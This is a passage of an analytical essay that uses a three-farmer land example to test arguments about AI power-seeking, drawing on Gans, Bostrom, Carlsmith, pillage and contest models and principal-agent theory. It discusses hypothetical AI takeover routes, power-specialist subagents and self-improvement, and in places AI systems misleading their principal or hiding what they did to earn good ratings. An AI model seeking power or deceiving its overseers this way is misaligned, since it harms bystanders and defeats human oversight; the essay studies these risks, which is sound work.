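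The land example shows this if the 90 hectares are not all equally good. Suppose 40 of them are marsh, where Ben and Cal cut reeds and which Ada cannot yet use. If Ada devotes the produce of θ hectares to drainage research, the usable total rises to *r*(θ) = 50 + 8√θ. She does best with θ = 16. She then takes 82 hectares, uses the produce of 16 for research, and has 66 for her own purposes instead of 50. Ben and Cal are left with 8 hectares of marsh. If research were 50% more productive, so that *r*(θ) = 50 + 12√θ, the produce of about 11 hectares would be enough to drain the whole marsh and leave Ben and Cal with nothing.

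Ben and Cal's reeds were safe only while Ada couldn't use the marsh, so a forecast based on what people use today could badly underestimate how much an AI would take. But the model assumes that the AI always wants more of what the resources produce. Technology can make more resources usable, but it doesn't make a limited want unlimited. If Ada wants only as much wheat as 50 hectares of ordinary fields can grow, she has no reason to drain the marsh.

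If Ada's wants are limited, better technology can lower her satiation point. An AI that doubled wheat yields would let her grow the same amount on 25 hectares, leaving 65 for her neighbours. Whether an AI raises or lowers her demand for land depends on whether it mainly finds new uses for land or ways to meet her existing wants with less of it. It might also suggest projects she would never have thought of, which is harder to model and could matter more.

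### An AI that is unsure whether it has finished

Bostrom argues that even a goal with a definite end can lead an AI to keep using resources. In the version Gans discusses, the AI has to make one million paperclips and stop. It can't be certain it counted correctly, so it makes some more to be safe. If the goal is exactly one million, it counts them over and over and builds ever better counting equipment. *Superintelligence 12* explains, for a goal of ten paperclips, that becoming slightly more certain is always worth more to this AI than doing nothing.

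This reasoning depends on the AI giving no weight to the resources it uses. Suppose Ada wants a secure grain store, which is worth 100 to her and has a 1% chance of failing. Each extra hectare devoted to spare stock and inspections halves that chance. The first hectare is then worth 0.5, the second 0.25, and the fortieth less than a trillionth. If the AI ignores what else the land could do, it still takes the fortieth, because the gain is above zero. If it subtracts 0.01 for each hectare it uses, it stops after six. Even a very small concern for money, effort or the neighbours is therefore enough to stop the AI from taking more.

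Unlike a paperclip maker, Ada's AI can ask someone whether the job is done. Gans suggests that complete trust in a human's judgement of whether the goal has been met might solve the problem. He thinks the problem may return if that trust is less than perfect and the AI is stronger than the human.

The AI's goal in asking therefore matters. An AI aligned in the narrow sense treats Ada's answer as evidence about its task, so it can stop when she says that the barn is safe enough. An AI trying to make the barn as safe as possible has no reason to stop then, since Ada can't be certain that the barn is safe either. And if the AI's goal is to hear Ada say that she is satisfied, it may learn to mislead her. Carlsmith warns that an AI trained on human ratings might similarly earn good ones by hiding what it has done.

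So Bostrom's argument doesn't apply in its original form to an AI that really defers to Ada. But asking her may not protect Ben and Cal. If the AI offers to halve an already tiny risk by taking another field, and she gives up nothing, she may well say yes. She would refuse only if she thought the risk was already small enough to accept, or cared about who loses the field.

### Caring about the neighbours

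In the jungle model, people care only about what they have themselves. Suppose instead that Ada also cares about Ben and Cal, and that her AI divides the 90 hectares so as to maximise

ln(own land) + 0.25 × [ln(Ben's) + ln(Cal's)].

The logarithm, ln, keeps rising as someone gets more land, but each extra hectare adds less than the last. Ada therefore has no satiation point. The 0.25 means she gives each neighbour's term a quarter of the weight of her own.

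Ada keeps 60 hectares and leaves 15 for each of the other two. One more hectare would be worth about 1/60 to her, but Ben's loss of it would be worse for her by 0.25 × 1/15, which is also 1/60, so she gains nothing by taking more or giving more back. Premise 2 is true of this Ada because she could use all 90 hectares, yet everyone still ends up with some land.

| Weight on each neighbour | Ada keeps | Ben and Cal get, each |
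|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 75 | 7.5 |
| 0.25 | 60 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 |

Ben and Cal had 30 hectares each before Ada acquired the AI, so each loses half his land if she gives them both a weight of 0.25. They lose nothing only if Ada cares about them as much as about herself, which is a lot to expect if they are her neighbours and even more if they are strangers. Her concern also has to extend to each of them. If she gives Ben a weight of 0.25 and Cal none, she keeps 72 hectares, Ben gets 18, and Cal gets nothing.

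The logarithm may make Ada look kinder than she is. It gives a neighbour's first scrap of land such a high value that she leaves everyone something as long as she cares about them at all. If we use square roots instead, with the same weight of 0.25, she keeps 80 hectares and leaves 5 to each neighbour. If the value of land is proportional to its area, she keeps all 90, because a hectare of her own is always worth four times as much to her as a hectare of Ben's.

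Scruples may work differently from weights. If Ada thinks it is wrong to take Ben's fields, she may refuse no matter what she would gain, and Ben then keeps all 30 hectares. But *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* concedes that people sometimes compromise their scruples, and Carlsmith considers human power-seeking dangerous even when ethics, constraints and incentives restrain it.

Ada's concern for her neighbours can help them only if it affects what her AI does. Carlsmith observes that a cleaning robot or a financial manager presumably doesn't need to know its user's preferences about politics or romantic partners. Similarly, an AI that manages Ada's farm might know everything about her crops and nothing about her affection for Cal. It might fill the gap with ordinary moral knowledge. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, when asked to imagine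 being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up research. This is some evidence that a language model can recognise limits nobody has stated. But GPT-4o was only answering a question in a conversation, and Carlsmith stresses that understanding what people want is different from pursuing it.

Even if the AI does exactly what Ada wants, Cal may lose his 15 hectares. Ben is stronger than Cal and can use up to 50, so in the jungle he takes Cal's share and ends up with 30. This is a disaster by Ada's own standard, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. To prevent it, she has to protect Cal as well as leave him alone, but the jungle model doesn't include protection or gifts.

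If Ada can't protect Cal, she may leave less land for Ben and Cal overall. Suppose her preferences take the square-root form and she knows Ben will seize whatever she leaves for Cal. She then keeps about 85 hectares and leaves about 5, all of which goes to Ben. She would have left 10 in total if Cal's share had been safe.

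## What it takes to become the strongest

The example placed Ada at the top of the ranking, but a newly activated AI probably wouldn't start there. As Gans points out, an AI built to make paperclips learns how to make them, but it has no special means of taking resources from others or protecting its own. On his scale, where the strongest human has a strength of 1, the AI's strength is arguably 0. For premise 1 to hold, the AI has to become stronger, and someone has to supply the resources for that.

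### The price of strength

Gans treats strength as something the AI can buy. It spends resources on better ways to acquire things, which might be anything from clever trading to violence. Reaching strength *y* costs *c*(*y*), and each further step costs at least as much as the one before. In return, the AI gets everything that weaker people hold. If *f*(*s*) is the amount that people of strength *s* hold, the AI ends up with

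∫₀ʸ *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*).

The AI doesn't value strength for its own sake, so it picks the *y* that makes this difference largest. A small increase in strength brings in *f*(*y*), the holdings of the people it has just overtaken, and costs *c*′(*y*). The AI keeps getting stronger as long as the gain exceeds the cost.

Gans's Proposition 2 gives two conditions, either of which is enough to make the AI climb to *y* = 1. The first is that *f*(*s*) > *c*′(*s*) for every *s*, so everybody owns more than it costs to overtake them. The second is that *f*′(*s*) ≤ *c*″(*s*) for every *s* and *f*(1) > *c*′(1), so the profit from overtaking one more person never grows on the way up but is still positive for the strongest person. The second condition implies the first, because a profit that never grows and ends positive must have been positive throughout. The second is still convenient when we know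 that the profit never grows, because then we only have to check the strongest person.

Suppose people ranked from 0 to 1 own 100 units in total, spread evenly, so that *f*(*s*) = 100. If *c*(*y*) = 40*y*², the cost of a further step is 80*y*, which is below 100 even at the top, so the AI continues to the top. If *c*(*y*) = 60*y*², the cost of a further step is 120*y*, which reaches 100 at *y* ≈ 0.83, so the AI stops there.

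| Cost of strength *y* | Strength chosen | AI takes | AI spends | AI keeps | Others keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40*y*² | 1 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 60*y*² | 0.83 | 83.3 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 16.7 |

When gaining strength takes more resources, the weaker five-sixths of the population lose everything and the strongest sixth lose nothing. The AI could overtake the strongest sixth too, since overtaking everyone would bring in 100 units and use up 60. It doesn't, because overtaking them would use more resources than they own. The resources used to gain strength are lost to everyone, so even when gaining strength takes fewer resources, other people lose 100 units but Ada gains only 60.

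The formula assumes that people stronger than the AI leave it alone, which they wouldn't do in a jungle. If the AI stops at 0.83, it has 41.7 units, but a sixth of the population is strong enough to take them. Going to the top would leave it with 40 units that nobody can take. That seems a small loss for so much safety, and Gans mentions that the AI would want power to protect itself as well as to acquire things. So an AI with a reason to become fairly strong may also have a reason to become the strongest.

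*The curse of wealth and power* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2004) shows that the second strongest person can end up poorer than someone weaker. In its model, everyone decides at the same time whether to seize the wealth of one weaker person, at a small cost. Whoever seizes a person's wealth also gets whatever that person has seized. When there are three people and the stronger ones start out richer, the only equilibrium is for the strongest to rob the second strongest, who ends up with nothing. The second strongest doesn't rob the weakest, because the strongest would take the proceeds, so the weakest keeps everything he had. With more people, someone weaker than the second strongest can still expect to end up richer than she does, if the cost is small enough.

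Second place was much better in the land example, where Ben got 40 hectares because Ada had no use for more than 50, whereas people in the 2004 model always want more wealth. The result also depends on how wealth is spread at the start, and it can fail if everyone begins with the same amount. But the result suggests that an AI could leave Ada worse off by making her strong enough to collect other people's wealth but too weak to keep it.

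### Early gains and a rich principal

The AI in Gans's model starts with no resources, so it can only get stronger by using what it has already taken. At every level of strength, what it has taken must exceed the cost of getting slightly stronger. This requires *c*(0) = 0, meaning that the AI can take from the very weakest people at no cost. Gans notes that philosophers usually imagine it doing this by persuading people or trading services with them.

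Both price lists above allow this, because 100*y* is greater than 60*y*² all the way to the top. The climb is harder when the weak are also poor. Suppose the 100 units are spread so that *f*(*s*) = 200*s*, which gives the weakest people almost nothing and the strongest the most. Suppose also that strength costs 40*y*. An AI that reached the top would spend 40 units and take 100, leaving it with 60. But at *y* = 0.2 it would have spent 8 units and taken only 4. An AI that starts with nothing can't cover that shortfall, so it never leaves the bottom.

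Ada can cover it. If she gives the AI slightly more than 4 units of her own, it gets through the unprofitable stretch, breaks even at *y* = 0.4, and finishes with 60 units more than she put in. A small amount of starting capital then makes the difference between taking nothing and taking everything. (The example also shows that Proposition 2's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The weakest people cost more to overtake than they own, yet an AI that can afford to go to the top does so.)

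Ada's wealth doesn't make the AI aim for more strength, though. If she contributes *W* units, the AI maximises *W* plus the same difference as before, and adding a constant doesn't change which *y* is best. Her wealth only lets the AI reach a level of strength that was already worth having.

If her wants are limited, wealth even makes her less of a threat. Suppose she wants 50 units, reaching strength *y* uses up 40*y*² units, and the 100 units are again spread evenly. If she starts with nothing, the AI must reach strength 0.69 and take everything from more than two-thirds of the population. If she already has 20 units, it can stop at 0.35.

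A principal also gives the AI a legal owner, which Gans's paperclip maker lacks. The law protects Ada's property while the AI is still too weak to guard it, and she can buy computers, hire people and sign contracts. This may matter more in practice than the size of her contribution. An AI acting alone would have to acquire its first resources with no recognised right to keep them.

### Stronger than each, or stronger than all

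So far, the AI has only had to beat people one at a time. Suppose Ada has a strength of 5 with her AI, while Ben and Cal have 3 each. She can rob either of them alone, but if they can combine their strengths, they have 6 and can stop her.

Jordan (2006), in *Pillage and property*, studies this kind of situation using pillage games. Any group can take from any less powerful group, and a group's power can depend on what its members own. Taking uses up no resources and always succeeds. Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023), in *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, add differences in personal strength. A group's power is then the sum of its members' strengths plus the fraction of total wealth they own. A change in ownership goes through if the people who would gain from it have more combined power beforehand than the people who would lose. Anyone who would neither gain nor lose takes no part.

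If the wealth is the 90 hectares, each person's 30 hectares add a third to their power. Ada then has 5⅓, and Ben and Cal have 3⅓ each. Ben and Cal could rob her together. But Ada could rob Ben while Cal stays out, which would raise her power to 5⅔, and then rob Cal. With all 90 hectares, her power would be 6. Ben and Cal couldn't take anything back, because their combined power would also be 6 and they would need more than she has.

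Kerber and colleagues prove that one person can hold everything securely only if that person's strength is at least the sum of everyone else's minus 1. With a strength of 5 against Ben's 3 and Cal's 3, Ada just meets this condition, because 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. Her holding everything is then the only secure division. If Ben and Cal had 3.1 each, no division of the land would be secure, because each one would have some group able and willing to overturn it.

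The strength Ada needs depends heavily on how many people oppose her at once. If she had ten neighbours, each with a strength of 3, she would need only slightly more than 3 to beat any one of them, but at least 29 to hold everything against all of them. Premise 1 is therefore much easier to believe if it means that Ada's AI could beat any one person than if it means that the AI could hold out against everyone at once. A forecast of total exclusion depends on the second, stronger claim, unless something keeps the others from uniting.

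Personal strength may also matter less than property. In Jordan's leading example, a group's power is its total wealth. Ada then needs more than half of the land, however many opponents she has. With 46 hectares, she is more powerful than everyone else combined and can take the other 44. This version fits a world where power consists of things money can buy, such as guards, lawyers and computing capacity. An AI could get Ada more than half of the land through trade alone.

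### Why the weaker ones may not unite

After Ada robs Ben but before she robs Cal, Ben and Cal together still have 6⅓ to her 5⅔, so they could take the land back. Whether they do depends on what each expects to happen next.

Ben and Cal might not ally against Ada even if they would certainly win. *Coalition formation under power relations* (Piccione and Razin, 2009) assumes that people care only about their rank in society. Members of a more powerful group rank above members of a less powerful one, and within a group the stronger person ranks higher. Suppose Ben is very slightly stronger than Cal, and Ada and Cal form a group. Ada then ranks first, Cal second and Ben third. Cal would gain nothing by joining Ben to overthrow Ada, because Ben would then rank first and Cal would still rank second.

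With more people, Piccione and Razin find arrangements that last whatever the exact relative strengths of groups. In one of these, the most powerful group consists of the strongest person, the third strongest, the fifth strongest and so on, and it can beat everyone else combined. So if Ada's AI makes her the strongest individual, she may not need to be stronger than the whole population, because about half of it has a reason to side with her.

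With seven people, the top group contains numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7. Numbers 3, 5 and 7 would each move up a place if they dropped number 1, their leader. But suppose all seven are nearly equal in strength, so that a larger group always beats a smaller one. Number 1 could then join with 2, 4 and 6 and push the other three into the last three places. If 3, 5 and 7 foresee this, they will keep their leader.

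Piccione and Razin also report an earlier result that Piccione and Rubinstein left out of their jungle article. Among more than six people of nearly equal strength, some group could always improve every member's rank by breaking away, so no arrangement lasts if nobody considers how the others would respond. A forecast about Ada would therefore have to account for what the others expect as well as how strong they are.

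Distrust can also protect the weak. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) require that a ruling coalition can defeat any challenger and that no part of it can break away and rule in its place. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cal have strengths of 5, 3.1 and 3, and anyone who loses power has no further say. Ben and Cal could remove Ada, but Ben could then remove Cal, so Cal refuses to join him. Ada could remove either of them with the other's help, but she could then remove her helper, so both refuse to help her. All three therefore share power. If the AI raises Ada's strength from 5 to 7, she can defeat Ben and Cal together and no longer needs their consent.

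The two kinds of model predict different outcomes when Ada is stronger than each neighbour but weaker than the two combined. In the pillage game with strengths of 5, 3 and 3, Cal stands aside while Ada robs Ben, and she ends up with everything. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, fear of being next keeps all three in power. It seems most realistic that people who could lose their land would look ahead at least one step, which favours Ben and Cal. But an AI that is good at persuasion could weaken the fear of being next, for example by convincing Cal that Ada only wants Ben's fields.

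Coalitions can also exclude someone when nobody is dominant. For three people of similar strength, say 3.4, 3.2 and 3.2, Kerber and colleagues look for a "stable set", a collection of divisions that can't overturn one another but can overturn every division outside the collection. The only such set consists of the three divisions in which two people each have half of the land and the third has none. Ada could be left out despite being the strongest, so a small advantage doesn't guarantee her a share, and losing land to an alliance may be a greater danger for Ben than losing it to her AI.

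### When fighting is costly and uncertain

In all these models except Gans's and the 2004 one, using force takes no resources, and in all of them the stronger side always wins. Another group of economic models, often called contest models, drops both assumptions. *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box* (Houba and Luttens, 2025) summarises several. Skaperdas (1992) examined how people divide their resources between production and coercion, and found that they may trade voluntarily even without enforceable property rights. Hirshleifer (1995) studied what keeps anarchy stable or makes it break down, including the roles of social norms and outside threats. Grossman and Kim (1995) distinguished the technology of attack from that of defence.

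To see how much these changes can matter, suppose Ada and Ben fight over the 60 hectares they have between them, and Cal stays out. Ada spends *x* and Ben spends *y*, both measured in hectares' worth of produce. Ada's AI makes her spending *k* times as effective as Ben's, and she gets *kx*/(*kx* + *y*) of the land.

Another unit of spending gains Ada 60*ky*/(*kx* + *y*)² hectares and Ben 60*kx*/(*kx* + *y*)². Each stops spending when the next unit would gain only one hectare. Both conditions can hold only if *x* = *y*, so each spends 60*k*/(*k* + 1)².

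| Ada's advantage *k* | Land: Ada, Ben | Each spends | Left after spending: Ada, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 30 | 15 | 15, 15 |
| 4 | 48, 12 | 9.6 | 38.4, 2.4 |
| 9 | 54, 6 | 5.4 | 48.6, 0.6 |

In the jungle, the slightest advantage would let Ada take everything she wanted. Here, Ben still has 6 hectares when her spending is nine times as effective as his, but defending them uses up 90% of what they produce, which leaves him almost nothing to live on. The table also shows that less goes to waste as the contest becomes more one-sided. Ada and Ben spend 30 units between them when they are equals and about 11 when she has a ninefold advantage. An AI could therefore make the two of them richer in total even though it ruins Ben.

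These figures depend on the formula, and an advantage counts for more in some kinds of conflict than in others. If the land were divided in proportion to the square of effective spending, a fourfold advantage would win Ada 16/17 of it instead of 4/5 when both spent the same amount. The outcome gets closer to the jungle's as an advantage counts for more.

Chance could also decide a fight, a possibility Richter and Rubinstein raise but don't develop. Suppose Ada's AI has a 90% chance of winning any one dispute, and a single defeat would end its campaign, perhaps because a court orders Ada to switch it off. It has only a 35% chance of beating ten opponents in a row. Winning may make it stronger and improve its later odds, but it still has to win the early disputes. If a defeat meant losing her own 30 hectares, Ada might prefer not to start.

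Uncertainty matters less to an alliance than it might seem, because allies have to divide what they win. *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests* (Sánchez-Pagés, 2007) models people who form groups before they spend resources on fighting. The prize is rival, so its value never increases with group size. If Ben asks Cal for help, he improves his chances of winning the land, but Cal also gains a claim to it.

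Whoever already has the land may have an advantage. Houba and Luttens describe a model by Hafer (2006) in which conflict comes to favour incumbent landholders, even if attack and defence are equally effective and everyone starts in the same position. This would help Ben and Cal at first. But if Ada took their fields, she would become the incumbent, and the same advantage would make it harder for them to get the fields back.

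Houba and Luttens consider a stronger party who can rearrange only part of what the weaker person has, because property rights protect the rest. They suppose that coercion comes before trade, so the stronger party can use it to improve its bargaining position. They conclude that trade rarely begins from the jungle allocation. If Ada's AI could seize only Ben's outlying fields, it might be more profitable to threaten to take them unless Ben sold her the fields next to her house at a low price. Ben would then lose land in what looked like an ordinary sale.

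### How long a lead could last

So far Ben's and Cal's strengths have stayed the same while Ada's AI grew stronger. In reality they might get AIs of their own, and she would have to finish before they caught up.

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), reviews Bostrom's reasons for expecting a single AI project to gain a permanent lead. An AI's parts can all share one goal, so it avoids much of the waste and disloyalty of large human organisations. It can also keep its methods secret, and rivals who discover a better method still need time to switch to it.

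Wu's main reply is that dominance depends on the gap between the leader and everyone else, so no particular level of ability guarantees it. The gap may shrink if the leader runs into diminishing returns while others are still making easy progress. A large gap also has to last long enough for the leader to use it. Rivals have the easier task because they only need to find a way to resist. Wu points out that scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 but the first atomic bomb came in 1945, and that having the bomb did not give the United States control of the world.

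These are arguments about what is possible, and Wu offers no measurements of how long leads in AI last. The comparison with the bomb may also be too reassuring, since a capable AI could shorten the time between a discovery and its use. But the point about the gap is consistent with the models. In the jungle, Ada's rank matters rather than her absolute ability, and the ranking doesn't change if everyone's AI improves equally.

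Even a lead of a few months could have lasting effects, depending on where power comes from. Suppose Ada uses her strength of 5 to take all 90 hectares, and then Ben and Cal acquire AIs that raise them from 3 to 5 each. Together they have 10 against her 6, which includes what the land adds, so they can take it back. In Jordan's example, where wealth is the only source of power, their new AIs wouldn't help them, because she would already own everything. Property law makes our own world somewhat like Jordan's example, at least for land that Ada has bought, since the sellers can't demand it back just because they now have better AIs.

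Ada's advantage also depends on whether she owns the company that develops the AI or is only one of its customers. If she rents a model that Ben can rent too, she can get ahead of him only by affording more use of it or using it better. But a developer can keep its best model for itself or offer it only to selected users, in which case money alone may not be enough for Ben to catch up. The person most likely to satisfy premise 1 is therefore someone who controls access to a leading AI.

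Public rankings of AI models offer some evidence about the size of such leads, because they can show how often the top position changes hands and how long models that anyone can download take to match the leader. Frequent changes and short delays would be evidence against one principal staying ahead for long. But the rankings do not cover models that developers keep internal, so a company ranked third could be using a better model than any on the list.

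High scores on mathematics or programming tests also don't measure strength in Gans's sense. A model could lead every ranking and still be unable to get Ada one more hectare if her neighbours won't sell and the courts protect them. But a model only slightly better than its rivals at bidding for land could win her one auction after another, because the highest bidder gets the whole prize.

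## Whether the AI's gains reach its principal

Even if an AI wins every auction for land, Ada gains only if it uses the land for her. Premise 4 assumes it will, but people who hire others to act for them have always had reason to doubt that those they hire will serve their interests. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. An agent may want different things from its principal, and the principal usually can't see everything the agent does.

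### What delegation costs

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the standard account, which Jensen and Meckling published in 1976. They divided the costs of using an agent into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour, and a "residual loss", the value lost because the agent still makes some decisions differently than the principal would. Suppose a perfectly faithful manager would earn Ada 100 from her farm. The manager she hires earns her 85, she spends 5 on inspections, and he spends 3 on an insurance bond. Her residual loss is 15, and the agency costs total 23.

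An AI need not want leisure or a grander office, as a human manager might, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that its decisions will still diverge from Ada's. She can't write down everything she wants, and the AI optimises what she wrote. An AI told to resolve customers' complaints quickly may close them unresolved. Ada's AI may also rely on information that she never sees and would have rejected, such as a seller's web page. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a user who tells an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user hasn't said which website to use, which customers to target, or how to market the goods, so the AI has to decide these things itself.

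If Ada gets her AI from a company, the company has interests too. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models an agent that chooses which language model to run and how much computing to spend on a task, while the principal sees only the result. The agent receives a share of the result's value. Suppose *x* units of computing produce results worth 20√*x* to Ada, and each unit costs the agent 1. The ideal amount is 100 units, which produces 200 and leaves 100 after costs. If the agent gets half of the value, it stops at 25 units, because any further unit would cost it more than it earned. The results are then worth 100. Ada keeps 50, the agent makes a profit of 25, and the remaining 25 of the possible gain is lost. Half is still the best share for Ada to offer in this example, because a larger one would lead the agent to use more computing but leave her with less.

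Losses like these weaken premise 4 without refuting it, since Ada still gets much of the benefit. They don't make her neighbours any safer. If the AI takes 20 hectares from Ben, he loses all 20 even if the company keeps 5 as its fee.

### When the agent is stronger than the principal

The usual remedies require an agent that the principal can understand and a court can punish. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that monitoring works only if Ada can follow what the AI is doing, and incentives work only if she knows what motivates it. For example, a share of the profits won't influence an AI that isn't motivated by profit. *Governing AI Agents* adds that AI systems can already deceive people by strategically withholding information, and that how to find out what a system "knows" is an open scientific problem.

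Contracts are also weak because, as Thompson notes, nobody could enforce one against an AI stronger than every human institution. Gans thinks economists' tools can't eliminate large risks even in theory, and that the only sure way to prevent a powerful agent from doing harm is to take away its freedom to act. But then Ada would lose the benefit of having the AI.

Economists' models might still be useful for estimating how large the losses are likely to be. The economist Robin Hanson thought so, and argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* on Overcoming Bias that AI researcher Paul Christiano's fear of humans losing control to AI systems didn't fit the large literature on agency failures. Stuart Armstrong replied, in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, that Hanson's point depends entirely on institutions or rivals being able to stop AIs from abusing their position.

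For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and talked to specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that contracts are enforceable and that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Because of the second assumption, they can't show that Ada is safe from a disastrous action she never thought of. Classic models usually assume that the principal knows the agent's bias as well, which *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers unrealistic for AI.

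Carlier and Davidson offer two reassurances. If people couldn't enforce contracts with AIs, they would soon notice and stop using the AIs. AIs are also easy to copy, so competition between them might limit what each one can keep for itself. The first point helps only if people can still stop using the AIs when they notice the problem. The second is more persuasive for AIs that anyone can rent than for a single AI far ahead of the rest, which is the case premise 1 describes.

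### Gans's three conditions

Gans defines the control problem for a person of strength *s* who can switch on an AI of strength *s*ₐ. It arises if three things are true:

1. The AI and the person have different interests.
2. The AI's ideal amount of resources is greater than the total that people of strength *s* or less hold, which is ∫₀ˢ *f*(*t*) d*t*.
3. The AI is stronger than the person, so *s*ₐ > *s*.

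In the jungle equilibrium, a person whose AI acts for its own purposes can lose everything to it. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cal have 30 hectares each, Ben is the strongest and Cal the weakest, and Ada's AI is stronger than Ada but weaker than Ben. The AI can take 60 hectares, Ada's and Cal's. If it has its own uses for more than 60, it takes all 60 and Ada is left with nothing. If it has uses for only 20, it may take them all from Cal, and Ada may lose nothing.

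An AI no stronger than Ada can't rob her either, but it can't seize anything for her that she couldn't seize herself. To benefit from a stronger AI, she needs it to share her interests. A perfectly loyal AI poses no control problem, however strong it is and however much land it takes. But that protects only Ada, because the definition doesn't include anyone else's interests.

Gans describes a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) in which a loyal AI lets its owner keep the off-switch because she sometimes has information it lacks. Suppose the AI estimates that a new irrigation channel has a 60% chance of leaving its owner, Ada, 10 better off and a 40% chance of leaving her 10 worse off. Building it without asking is worth 2 to her on average. If Ada knows which case is true and can stop the AI, the plan is worth 6 on average, because she lets it go ahead only when she would gain.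 The AI therefore does better by deferring to her. Now suppose the channel also dries out Ben's fields and leaves him 20 worse off. Both figures stay the same because they include only Ada's gains and losses, and Ben has no switch to stop the AI.

### Why an AI might not build a stronger one

Gans's most original argument is that the control problem could stop a paperclip AI from becoming dangerous. An AI that starts with no power has to get it somehow, and he makes two assumptions about how:

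- **A1:** An AI can improve itself only by employing one or more other AIs with specific goals.
- **A2:** Gaining power requires capabilities for accumulating power.

A1 is based on the idea that specialists do better than generalists, as Charles Babbage argued about mental work in 1832. A paperclip AI might create a research specialist to find a way to turn wood products into metal for paperclips, and a power specialist to attack buildings and dismantle them for their metal. If A1 and A2 both hold, the AI can't gain power without switching on a power specialist.

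Proposition 3 states that no AI will do this unless it is a power accumulator itself. The proof runs as follows:

1. The paperclip AI has a strength of 0, so a power specialist becomes stronger than it by gaining any power at all.
2. The specialist's only goal is to accumulate power, so it spends all its resources on that.
3. It returns nothing to the paperclip AI. A rule that it must hand over whatever it doesn't need for gaining power makes no difference, because nothing is left over.
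4. The paperclip AI would therefore make no paperclips if it switched the specialist on, and it will make some if it doesn't. It leaves the specialist off.

A research specialist is safe to switch on because it has no power and the paperclip AI can withhold resources from it. The research specialist won't create a power specialist either, because the same proof applies to it. If it did, the danger would only be delayed by one generation of AIs.

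The paperclip AI then has to get everything through voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that its existence can't make humans worse off. That conclusion seems too strong for real markets. If Cal rents his 30 hectares and Ada's AI buys them from his landlord, the buyer and the seller both gain, but Cal may have nowhere to farm.

In Ada's case, the argument connects premises 1 and 4. If her AI can't rely on a stronger successor to remain loyal, it has a reason not to build one, and premise 1 may fail. If it can, both premises become more plausible. So Ben and Cal may be safest if nobody can solve the control problem and every AI knows it.

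### How certain the AI has to be

An AI that maximises an expected quantity would risk losing control if the odds of keeping it were good enough. In a 2017 Digitopoly blog post, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, Gans instead claims that the paperclip AI would have to be 100 percent certain of keeping control before it took the risk.

Suppose Ada's AI can get her 30 hectares, while a stronger successor would get her 50 if it stayed loyal and nothing if it didn't. An AI that maximises her expected number of useful hectares builds the successor if the chance of loyalty is above 60%. If she could use all 90 hectares, any chance above one in three would be enough. For a paperclip maker whose successor could increase output from 30 to 30 million, any chance above one in a million would be enough.

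This difficulty doesn't arise in the proof, which treats the specialist's disloyalty as certain. If the specialist might be loyal, self-restraint is least likely in an AI with an open-ended goal, the kind Gans wanted to reassure readers about. A paperclip maker also has little reason to wait for someone else to build a safer successor, because nobody else is trying to fill the world with paperclips. Ada's AI has more to lose than a paperclip maker and less to gain. If losing everything would be unboundedly bad for Ada, as it is when her satisfaction is the logarithm of her land, her AI would have to be certain that the specialist was loyal.

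### Could the AI improve itself directly?

Gans accepts that his argument fails if an AI can change itself while committing itself to its original goal. It would then face no threat from a separate specialist, and it could reach the top of the ranking, as in his Proposition 2. He leaves open whether such an AI is possible.

If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* predicts that AIs will eventually be able to change themselves freely, perhaps by editing their own weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It also predicts that AIs able to improve themselves will do so, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal.

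The legal scholar Peter Salib thinks this overlooks the danger to the AI. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that an AI may end up with different goals after retraining itself, which would be as bad as creating a rival for the AI deciding whether to retrain.

Salib also considers exact copies, which need no new training. The copies have the same goals as the original, but if the original's goal is to maximise the amount of metal it bends itself, each copy will try to maximise its own bending, and the copies will compete. He expects goals like this to be common because training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself. Faster hardware is the easiest case, and Salib regards it as a relatively limited and low-risk improvement. He adds that an AI might have to do something conspicuous to get it, such as building a chip factory, which would give people a chance to intervene.

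Copies and faster hardware matter more in Ada's case than in Salib's. Salib asks whether an AI would turn itself into a superintelligence, whereas Ada's AI only has to outdo Ben and Cal. A thousand copies bidding and negotiating at once might be enough, and Ada can rent the computers to run them. If each copy's goal is to get land for Ada, the copies have much less reason to fight each other than if each wanted land for itself.

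Gans needs a clear distinction between research and power in addition to A2, which sounds almost true by definition. In his model, an AI can become stronger by finding new ways of trading. A research specialist that discovers a better way to bid at auctions makes the AI stronger, even though nobody built the specialist to seek power. Ada's AI might therefore move from research to gaining power without facing the decision in Proposition 3.

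### Could it trust its successor?

Thompson avoids Gans's argument by assuming what he calls a harder case, in which the superintelligence is "implicitly strong enough to control any sub-agents". This makes his results more striking, because they don't depend on the AI's helpers being a threat to it. But it doesn't show that Gans is wrong, since Gans's argument is about helpers that become stronger than the AI that made them.

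A paperclip AI might instead give the power specialist the goal of collecting resources on its behalf. Gans replies that the specialist couldn't be sure its work was finished. If it thinks it might still be needed, it won't switch itself off, and if it thinks it might need more power, it will keep accumulating power. The story of the AI that never stops counting its paperclips uses the same reasoning and has the same weakness. A specialist that gave even a little weight to the resources it used would eventually stop.

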